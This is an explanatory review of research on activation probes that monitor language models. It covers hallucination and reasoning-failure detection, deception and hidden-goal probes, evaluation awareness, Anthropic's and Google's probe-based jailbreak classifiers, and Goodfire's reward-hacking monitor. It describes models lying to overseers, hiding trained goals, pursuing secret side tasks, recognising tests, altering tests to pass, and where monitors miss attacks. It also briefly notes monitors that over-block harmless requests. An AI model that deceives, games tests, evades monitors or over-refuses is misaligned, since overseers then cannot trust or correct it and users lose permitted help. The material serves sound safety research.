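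At a false positive rate of 10%, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented entities in long factual answers, and the LoRA probe caught 72%. The team also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold, so that it declined to answer. On a set of hard factual questions, reducing invented answers by a useful amount also removed about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for production.

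Errors in Claude's labels may make the probes seem less accurate than they are. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. When the team inserted errors into Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Obeso and colleagues also tested probes on one model with text written by another. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. Most of what these probes detect is therefore available to any capable model that reads the answer, rather than private to the model that wrote it. The researchers mainly compared the probes with measures of uncertainty, so their results do not show how the probes would compare with a good LLM evaluator. An evaluator with a search engine has a clear advantage on facts that the chatbot's model never learned.

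These probes may not catch the shop's original problem, because Obeso and colleagues did not train them to find statements that contradict a document in the prompt, or false connections between real things. A 14-day limit and a 60-day limit are both ordinary, and the chatbot's mistake was to attach the wrong one to opened goods.

### Predicting failure without finding the fault

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. A developer who could find the step where the reasoning went wrong could restart the model from just before it, which would take less compute than starting again. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can find that step. They used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly 36,000 hard maths problems.

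To label a wrong solution, they went back to points along its reasoning and had the model finish from each point 8 or 16 times. They treated a point as recoverable if more than 10% of these attempts reached the right answer, either from there or from a later point. This gave three types of failure:

- In a capability gap, the model could not recover even from the beginning.
- In a partway failure, the model could recover at first, but not after a particular step, such as a sign error.
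- In a near miss, the model could still recover at every point tested, but happened to finish with a wrong answer.

The team first trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A baseline classifier that saw only the text reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger, using eleven simple features such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The team had decided beforehand to credit the activations only if the probe led by at least 0.05, and it did not. Combining the probe with the text features did improve on the text features alone, so the activations added some information, but the text alone is enough to match most of the probe's performance.

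The next table shows how often the probe gave a wrong solution at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Model | Capability gap | Partway failure | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 72% | 71% | 49% |
| 8 billion parameters | 80% | 81% | 47% |

At this threshold, the probe mostly caught failures that another attempt might have fixed. Its probabilities were well calibrated overall because wrong solutions were a minority of the data, so a developer who checked only calibration would not notice the problem. A second probe, trained on the success rates of the repeated attempts, ranked the failure types in the opposite order. On the larger model, the first probe scored a random partway failure as more likely to be correct than a random near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. Both used the same activations, so the ranking depended on how the team built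 and trained each probe.

Subhnil and colleagues trained probes to predict the position of the faulty step. They compared these with a rule that ignores the content and always guesses the same fraction of the way through, since the typical partway failure happens about 70% to 75% of the way in. On the smaller model, the probe came within two steps of the fault in 46.3% of cases and the rule in 46.9%. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two training set-ups. On the larger model, the team tested only a different kind of probe, which scored 43% against the rule's 50%.

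The failure may be due to the experiment as well as the activations. The labels for the faulty step are noisy because there were only 4 to 16 attempts per point, and the researchers think this noise is the main limit. In about half of the solutions, the activation used for the last step came from an earlier step. Repeated attempts remain the only tested way to find the fault. A search that used them found it within two steps 80% of the time, but it had an advantage because the same attempts defined the right answer.

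### Asking a code reviewer

Language models now write much of the code that companies use, and another model often reviews it for security flaws. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, compared asking an open-weight model whether code has security flaws with probing the model's activations as it reads the code. The probes are reader-model probes because a different program or person wrote the code.

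Wiryadi trained one linear probe for each of five reviewers on vulnerable Python functions paired with their repaired versions, covering four types of flaw. The test used 147 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types, each repaired by changing a single function. A method is correct on a pair if it gives the vulnerable version a higher risk score. The prompted reviewer's score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when Wiryadi asks whether the code is vulnerable.

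| Reviewer | Asked directly | Asked with examples | Asked to reason first | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44% | 45% | 58% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49% | 57% | 56% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 34% | 35% | 45% | 61% |
| Devstral-Small | 49% | 46% | 53% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50% | 49% | 56% | 63% |

The probe won more pairs than prompting in every row, but when the model was prompted to reason first, the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. Unless ties explain DeepSeek-Coder's low scores, the model usually rated the repaired function as riskier, and reversing its direct answers would have won about 66% of the pairs.

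Written verdicts were much less useful because the reviewers wrote the same word for both versions of a function in 72% to 97% of cases. Judges of answer quality have the same problem when they give two different replies the same score, such as an 8. The reviewers' token probabilities usually differed between the two versions even when the word was the same, so much of what a written verdict omits is available from those probabilities without a probe.

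A win rate of 61% to 67% is modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The task is also easier than real review, where nobody has a repaired version to compare with. Wiryadi has not yet turned the scores into a detector with a fixed threshold, and early tests on C and C++ code gave results no better than chance. All five reviewers are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so a company would have to repeat the comparison with a stronger model.

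### Probes for deception

In all these experiments, the researchers could check whether the answer was right. A wrong answer is a lie only if the model also represents the truth. An evaluator can compare a chatbot's false claim that it has no instructions about refunds with the instructions themselves. But if training gave the chatbot a hidden goal and it denies having one, the evaluator has nothing in the text to compare the denial with.

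In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained linear probes on pairs of prompts, one instructing the model to be honest and the other to deceive. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), they aimed to detect the intention to lie rather than the lie itself.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one of the staged scenarios on which Apollo tested its probes. The model plays a trading program called Alpha and receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it makes the trade anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it an opportunity to lie.

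Apollo reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the share caught fell to 73.2%. The original threshold was too low, so anyone who used it would have had a false positive rate above 1%. A wrong threshold doesn't affect how a probe ranks replies, so the probes may still separate honest from deceptive replies as well as Apollo reported.

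*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* notes that probes trained on such pairs also tend to flag fiction and role-play. They may have learned to distinguish factual from invented text, which would still give good results on many staged lies.

### Lies that training put there

Cooney and colleagues wanted to know whether lie detectors also work when no prompt tells the model to lie. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models into 13 models that each hide something. One treats every user as a woman. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes the feminine "allée" and states in its reasoning that the user is female. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says it doesn't.

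The team compared four detectors:

- a probe like Apollo's
- a new probe trained on the model's answers to follow-up questions about whether it lied
- a classifier of the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" after unrelated questions
- an LLM evaluator that reads the model's reasoning as well as its reply

The team scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. On models prompted to lie, the first three detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 trained models, the new probe fell to 0.65, and Apollo's method and the probability classifier fell to about 0.5. The LLM evaluator scored 0.82. That comparison favours the evaluator, because the team had used the models' reasoning to verify the models' hidden beliefs. The result still shows that a developer who can read a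 model's honest reasoning may not need a probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) points to a similar weakness on an earlier benchmark, where standard detectors often failed on new types of lie, especially when the conversation didn't reveal the lie.

A few months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results on hidden goals. It used far more training data, 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a false statement. Each false statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation, or occasionally a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model reads the conversation. In many conversations, a user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant answers yes or no, either truthfully or falsely. The most complex probe in the paper is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and from every token of the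 last exchange.

In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one of them had the goal and was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the conversations looked alike, so an evaluator that saw only the text could only guess. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. This is stronger evidence than any of the wrong-answer experiments that the activations contain information missing from the text. However, the probe might be responding to how familiar the goal is to the model, so the test doesn't establish that it detects lying.

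Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents, models that use software tools to complete a task. They told some of the agents to carry out a second, hidden task. After each action, the system added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best LLM monitors that read only the agents' actions.

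The monitors received neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The agents' activations may reflect both, so this extra information may explain part of the probes' narrow lead. But a probe could not succeed only by detecting the secret instruction, because actions before the agent began the hidden task counted as honest. The researchers also left Claude Opus 5.5 and similar commercial monitors out of their main comparison because these monitors blocked too many requests.

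### Recognising a test

A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test. Asking the model whether it is being tested could suggest to it that it is, which is a good reason to use a probe. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe for Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote questions such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and answered each once with "yes" and once with "no". The probe is the average difference between the activations at the two answers.

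The probe distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for a count of special characters. The team chose the best of 80 layers on the same dataset, which inflates the probe's score, and a text baseline that used all the words might have scored closer to it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to models of different sizes and reports that evaluation awareness increases predictably with size.

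Nguyen and colleagues then ran the probe on four collections of prompts designed to elicit deception. It classified every prompt from an insider-trading scenario as a test, along with 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of those about role-playing and 37% of a set of shorter, more realistic ones. It also gave test-like scores to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems. A high score may therefore mean only that the prompt resembles one from a benchmark.

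In a larger comparison, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six open-weight models to separate benchmark questions from real users' prompts, with a peak AUROC above 0.7 for every model. An LLM judge found no sign in the models' writing that they recognised a test in at least 93.9% of cases, and the correlation between its scores and the probes' was below 0.19. This leaves the same ambiguity as before, because either the models recognised tests without mentioning it or the probes detected a style of writing. Adding the probe's direction to the models' activations raised the judge's scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale, so the direction influences what the models write about tests. But one model already showed the same separation before instruction tuning, which suggests that some of it comes from general differences between kinds of text.

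*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether probes can predict when a model will emit a marker, rather than using the source of the prompt as the label. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four sets of prompts. Several ready-made directions from contrasting prompts, the approach that Nguyen and colleagues used, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

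Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders are an attempt to describe in words what a model represented about a test, which a probe's score can't show. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one module writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training rewards close reconstructions. In one staged scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but a description of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognized a test, while the model's own writing almost never mentioned it in most of them.

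These descriptions get general topics right about 64% of the time, but specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time. The method also covers only one layer at a time, and it needs much more computation than a probe because it generates text instead of calculating a single number. It is therefore better suited to investigating a few suspicious conversations than to checking all of a chatbot's traffic.

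### No certain labels for spontaneous deception

Nguyen and colleagues' results complicate the testing of deception probes, because if a model represents the insider-trading scenario as a test, its false answer to the boss may be closer to acting than to lying. Smith and colleagues argue that the shortage of trustworthy examples is the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone to achieve something, and they give several reasons why existing examples may not qualify.

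Some deceptive behaviour is closer to a reflex than to a plan. An opossum plays dead without considering what its predator will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may work the same way. To tell reflexive deception from planned deception, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the other party believes, as a poker player's bluff would.

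Role-play is another problem. In one benchmark example, a prompt makes the model a secret service agent at a facility under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. The benchmark counts this as dishonest. When the researchers told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always did.

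A prompt can also change what a model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

Researchers have tried to get around these problems, but each method is only a partial solution. Hollinsworth and colleagues label false statements instead of deceptive intentions. This works well for statements that contradict the conversation, but for a hidden goal they still have to assume that training gave the model the belief they intended. Other researchers take labels from the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a plan to deceive. If the model deceives without writing down a plan, its response is labeled honest. A probe that correctly detects this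 deception is then marked as giving a false positive, even though detecting such cases is what makes the probe valuable.

Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to escape. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need some way to detect the lie, so their test sets can include only lies that someone can already detect in at least one setting. A developer can run a deception probe on ordinary conversations and count its flags, which gives a good estimate of the false positive rate if real deception is rare. Developers have no similar way to estimate the false negative rate for spontaneous deception that a model never writes down.

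How much this matters depends on the claim a developer wants to make. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will help auditors find suspicious behaviour, from a strong hope, that they will support confident statements about what a model believes. For the weak hope, a probe can be useful even if it detects general misbehaviour instead of lying, because someone will investigate what it flags. The strong hope would require a developer to say, for example, that there is at least a 95% probability that a model has no hidden goal. A developer can't get that figure from a probe if there is no way to measure the probe's miss rate.

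## Systems in use at Anthropic, Google and Goodfire

Anthropic and Google use probes in live products to detect requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Goodfire sells a probe-based monitor to other companies. Probes for harmful requests are easier to test than probes for hidden intentions, because experts can usually label the requests from the text alone. Anthropic and Google have therefore been able to measure how many attacks their systems miss, at least on prompts they collected or commissioned.

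### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on synthetic conversations, which language models write from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what Claude may and may not help with. The filters block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the 2025 version, one language model checked the user's request and another checked Claude's reply. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these checks cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

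*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes three successive replacements. The first was an "exchange classifier", a single LLM that reads the reply together with the request and updates its verdict as Claude writes. It was more robust than the system it replaced but used 50% more compute. The second used two LLMs, a small one that screened every exchange and a larger one that checked the roughly 10% the small one passed on. The final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaces the small LLM with a linear probe on Claude's own activations.

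When the probe's score passes a threshold, an LLM fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines their logits, which are scores before the sigmoid function turns them into probabilities:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × LLM logit

Suppose the system blocks a reply whenever the final logit is above 0, and the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2. If the LLM gives it −3, the final logit is −0.25 and Claude's reply goes through. If the LLM gives it −2, the final logit is 0.2 and the system blocks the reply. So the LLM can overrule the probe, but only if its own logit is far enough below 0. In the cascade that the shop considered, the evaluator alone decided the outcome for each reply it received.

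### Scoring a reply before it is finished

The probe has to score the exchange at every token so that the system can stop a harmful reply while Claude is still writing it. But each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two training conversations open with the same chemistry homework question, and one of them later turns to weapons. If training applied the label to every token, the opening would be labeled harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other. This would push the probe's score for the opening towards 0.5, even though it is harmless in both.

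The team made two changes to the training to address this. The first is logit smoothing, which replaces each token's logit with the average of the last 16. If one stray token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have −2, the average is about −1.4, and the probe doesn't flag the text. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 3, the average is 3, so the probe flags the text. In live use, the system calculates an exponential moving average instead, because it needs to store only one number between tokens.

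The other change is a weighted loss. Let z̄ₜ be the smoothed logit at token t. The loss for an exchange is

loss = Σ wₜ · (cross-entropy at t), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are, and the team set it to 1. Tokens that the probe scores as harmful get nearly all the weight. The table shows the effect on a three-position exchange with smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 4.

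| True label of the exchange | Plain average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.37 | 4.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has found the harm at the third position, and the weighted loss barely penalises it for scoring the first two positions as harmless. The plain average would have pushed it to raise those two scores. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss penalises the false alarm about three times as heavily as the plain average does. The heavier penalty suits a live system, where one flag is enough to cut off the rest of the reply. McKenzie and colleagues' softmax rule uses similar weights, but applies them to the scores that make up the final verdict instead of to the training loss.

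The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people Anthropic had recruited to attack its systems. None of these people's attempts were in the training data. The team set each method's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The best probe, which read the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small screening LLM and nearly as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. Smoothing and weighting each helped on their own, but worked best together.

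Averaging the probe's logits with those of the Haiku-based LLM worked better than using either method alone, and better than averaging two LLMs. The probe's scores were less correlated with the LLM's than the two LLMs' scores were with each other, so the probe could correct more of the LLM's mistakes. The team chose the weights using the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the LLMs did.

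### Where the 40-fold saving comes from

The paper reports that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. Anthropic also puts the overhead at roughly 1% when the system is applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4. The two figures agree:

23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 = 0.89%

The calculation assumes that the two-classifier system the team rebuilt for its comparison had the same relative overhead as the original. The percentage would also be higher if the same monitor guarded a model that takes less computation to run, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 presumably does.

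The next table compares the four systems. Compute is given relative to the two-classifier design. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
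| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two LLMs | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and LLM together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 3.5. Moving to a newer, better-optimised LLM would have cut computation by a factor of three even without a cascade. The last two rows show that replacing the screening LLM with a probe cut it by a further factor of about eight. In the cascade of two LLMs, the screening model used about 77% of the computation, which left 6.4 units for the larger model. The probe does the screening with almost no computation. It also sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger model instead of 10%, which reduces the 6.4 units to 6.4 × 0.55 = 3.5, the figure in the table.

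*Constitutional Classifiers++* also mentions a 100-fold saving, measured in an offline test on exchanges about weapons. The test compared a cascade of this kind with running the Haiku-based LLM on everything. On live traffic, the probe passes on 5.5% of exchanges, so the saving over the same LLM is at most 18-fold.

The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 5.4-fold saving and a 0.036% refusal rate for the cascade of two LLMs, which has no probe. It mentions probes only as a further experiment. The longer paper reports a 40-fold saving and a 0.05% refusal rate for the system with the probe. Both texts call their system "production-grade", so a reader who has seen only one could easily attribute the wrong figures to the probe.

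### What the refusal and red-teaming figures support

The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged in a shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic without acting on the scores. The deployment ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Anthropic describes the figure as refusals of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Because the figure also includes any queries that were correctly flagged, the share of harmless queries the system would refuse is at most about 0.05%.

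The 87% drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. The team's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The probe system uses less compute than the two LLM-only systems that came before it but refuses more queries, about 14 more per 100,000 than the cascade of two LLMs, though few users would notice the difference at these levels.

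Anthropic paid red-teamers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on all eight questions. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts on the final system, nobody found one that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The red-teamers did find one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work.

One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries is the lowest rate of the four systems, but one vulnerability is too few to rank them with confidence. If the probe system were as vulnerable as the oldest design, testers would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, but they would still have a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as vulnerable as the two-LLM cascade, that chance would be 48%. Testers also refine one idea over many queries, so the queries are not independent and the evidence is weaker than these percentages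 suggest. The team also guarded different Claude models in different rounds and changed the questions and payments along the way. It is safest to conclude that the probe system is about as robust as the two-LLM cascade and uses an eighth of the compute.

The result doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks either. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-LLM cascade, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

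Anthropic thanks the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions of its system. An outside tester can show that a particular attack works, but can't measure the miss rate on real traffic or check how much compute the system uses, because the traffic, the training data and the sizes of the models are confidential. The refusal rate doesn't measure missed attacks either, because it counts only what the system flags.

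### Google's problem with long prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and programmers fill them with code, so a request for help with a cyberattack may be a few dozen tokens among several repositories of code. Because training on prompts this long takes so much compute, Kramár and colleagues trained almost all of their probes on short prompts and looked for an aggregation rule that would also work on long ones.

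They compared four main rules. Except in the linear probes, a small neural network first turns the activation at each token j into a shorter vector yⱼ.

- **Mean:** average the scores of all the tokens.
- **Attention:** take a weighted average, with weights that the probe learns, as in McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe.
- **MultiMax:** take the highest score of any single token.
- **Rolling mean:** take a weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens, then use the highest window.

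The last three can use several "heads", separate sets of learned weights whose results the probe adds up. For MultiMax with H heads, the formula is

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ), with h from 1 to H

An example with one head shows why the rule matters so much. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −2, and the probe flags a prompt if the total is above 0. Suppose also that the attention rule gives each token of the request about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the last column, the prompt is harmless, but one token scores 5 and gets only ordinary weight.

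| Rule | Request in a 40-token prompt | Request in a 900,000-token prompt | Harmless 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 5.0 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| MultiMax | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Rolling mean | 5.0 | 5.0 | −1.3 |

Even if the attention rule gives each of the request's 20 tokens 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, that is not enough, because their combined weight is only 60,000, against 900,000 for the ordinary tokens. MultiMax doesn't dilute the request's score in a long prompt, but each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores high enough to cause one, about 59% of prompts with 900,000 tokens contain at least one such token. The rolling mean finds the request and also averages each such token's score with those of nine neighbouring tokens, which makes a false alarm less likely.

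### Measured errors on long prompts

In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, the mean linear probe missed 99.13% of long attacks, and the rolling-mean probe they selected for further tests missed 3.03%. These percentages fit a set of 231 prompts, of which the mean probe missed 229 and the selected probe missed 7. The attention probe missed 87.88% and raised no false alarms on long prompts, which contradicts a statement in the paper that attention probes flag too much on long prompts.

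The table gives each method's overall error, combined over nine test sets. Five contain attacks and four contain harmless prompts. Two of the harmless sets are samples of ordinary use, one with short prompts and one with long ones. The other two are about legitimate security work, such as finding out how a past breach happened, with single questions in one and longer conversations in the other. The last column is a recalculation, explained below.

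| Method | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Overall error, as published | Overall error, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% | 12.3% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% | 8.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% | 7.3% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% | 7.0% |
| Rolling-mean probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% | 4.2% |
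| Rolling-mean probe, MultiMax rule in use | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% | 3.6% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% | 3.1% |

Google's moving-average probe follows the method from Anthropic's 2025 study. Kramár and colleagues trained it as a mean probe and added the moving average after training. It caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Anthropic's 2026 probe also uses a moving average, but smoothing and weighting during training prepare it for that. Google's figures show that a probe trained without these steps can flag many harmless conversations, but the two companies tested different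 kinds of harm, so the results don't show that the training made the difference.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it found a design about as good as the one the researchers made by hand. When the researchers resampled their results, their probe outperformed AlphaEvolve's 51% of the time and both linear probes every time.

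The random starting point of training affected a probe's error less than the probe's design did. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set. This typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points compared with the median run, while changing from the mean linear probe to the best design lowered it by 3.9 points. A developer with limited time is therefore better off trying several aggregation rules before training any one of them 100 times.

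### How Google weighs its mistakes

Combining error rates into a single number requires deciding how much each kind of mistake matters. Kramár and colleagues give a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on legitimate security questions. With these weights, flagging one more in every 100 ordinary prompts counts as much as missing ten more in every 100 attacks. Ordinary prompts far outnumber attacks, so even a low false positive rate on them would affect many users. A developer asking about a past breach has less reason to be surprised by an extra check.

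The published overall errors don't match the stated weights. They match the error rates for the individual test sets only if missed attacks have a weight of 2 instead of 5. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stated weights give an overall error of 3.1%, but the published figure is 2.04%. The last column of the table applies the stated weights to the paper's rounded error rates.

The choice of weights changes some of the rankings. With the published weights, the mean linear probe has a lower overall error than the moving-average probe, even though it misses almost every long attack. With a weight of 5, the mean linear probe has the highest error in the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest overall error either way.

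This conflicts with the claim in the paper's text that the rolling-mean probe with the MultiMax rule outperforms all the LLMs. The probe's published error of 2.50% is lower than Flash-Lite's but higher than Pro's and Flash's. If missed attacks are given a weight of 5, the probe does better than Pro but still not better than Flash. In the fourth version of the paper, Kramár and colleagues still claim better performance than language models in a figure caption, but in the introduction they claim only "comparable performance" to Flash and Pro, which is closer to the data. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the results don't establish that Flash is better than the best probes, but they certainly don't show that it is worse.

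Google tried eight alternatives to its prompt for the LLMs, and none brought a significant improvement. Unlike Anthropic, it didn't fine-tune any LLM on the probes' training data, though fine-tuning would probably have helped the LLMs.

All the methods had high error rates on some kinds of attack. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of a set of disguised requests written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21% of these, respectively.

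### Google's measured cascade

Flash was the most accurate single method, but Google's two-threshold cascade was more accurate. The cascade had the lowest error in the experiment when it sent 8% of prompts to Flash. By the cascade formula, that takes about a twelfth of the computation of running Flash on every prompt. The version mentioned earlier, which sends only about 2% of prompts to Flash, also had a lower error than Flash alone.

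Sending more than the best share of prompts to the LLM raised the error again. This makes sense if the two methods fail on different prompts, because past a certain point the LLM would replace correct decisions by the probe with wrong ones. For instance, the selected probe missed 2.4% of a set of publicly known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%.

Kramár and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which prompts the probe passes to a language model. The simpler method passes on every prompt whose score falls within a fixed distance of the probe's ordinary threshold. The better method sets the upper and lower limits separately, by testing many pairs on validation data. Separate limits help because a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts for much more than a miss, so the best range to check above the threshold differs from the best range below it. Pairing the probe with Flash worked better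 than pairing it with Pro at every cost level, even when the cost of Pro's reasoning was excluded.

These results come from test sets. Google's researchers write that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but this doesn't establish how closely the live probes resemble the selected one, what thresholds they use or whether an LLM checks their flags. Outsiders can use the paper's formulas to apply the aggregation rules to open-weight models, but they can't rerun the experiments because they lack Gemini's activations and the attack prompts that Google's security experts wrote.

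### Goodfire's monitors

Goodfire builds probes for other companies. Rakuten, a Japanese company, runs an AI agent, and Goodfire wanted to remove personal information from users' messages before the agent processed them further. It tried ordinary probes, attention probes and probes on sparse autoencoder features, all on a small "sidecar" model that reads the messages separately. These reader-model probes take more compute than Anthropic's or Google's because the sidecar has to run as well. To avoid training on real users' personal information, Goodfire had to train the probes on synthetic messages, even though they had to work on real ones.

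A more recent project concerns reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests instead of repairing the program. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes that detect it in real time. "Know" is a strong word for such a signal, but a monitor only needs the signal to be present when a model cheats and absent when it doesn't.

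In October 2026, Goodfire made a monitor available through Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. The monitor's reported recall is 94%, and its reported false positive rate is 8.7%. Both figures come from Goodfire, and press summaries of the launch disagree on the details. The rates alone don't show how many sessions Goodfire tested, who labelled them or how closely the harmless sessions resembled the bad ones. A buyer can measure how well the monitor works on its own sessions by labelling some of them and running the monitor on them.

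### How many flags are right

Even if the two rates are accurate, a buyer could badly misjudge what they mean. Suppose a company runs 100,000 sessions and one in 1,000 is bad. The monitor then does the following:

- It flags 94 of the 100 bad sessions and misses 6.
- It flags 8.7% of the 99,900 good sessions, which is 8,691.

Only 94 of the 8,785 flags are right, or about 1%. A reviewer who reads the flagged sessions in random order would look at about 93 of them for each bad one. In general, if r is the recall, f the false positive rate and p the share of sessions that are bad, the monitor's precision, or share of correct flags, is

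r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

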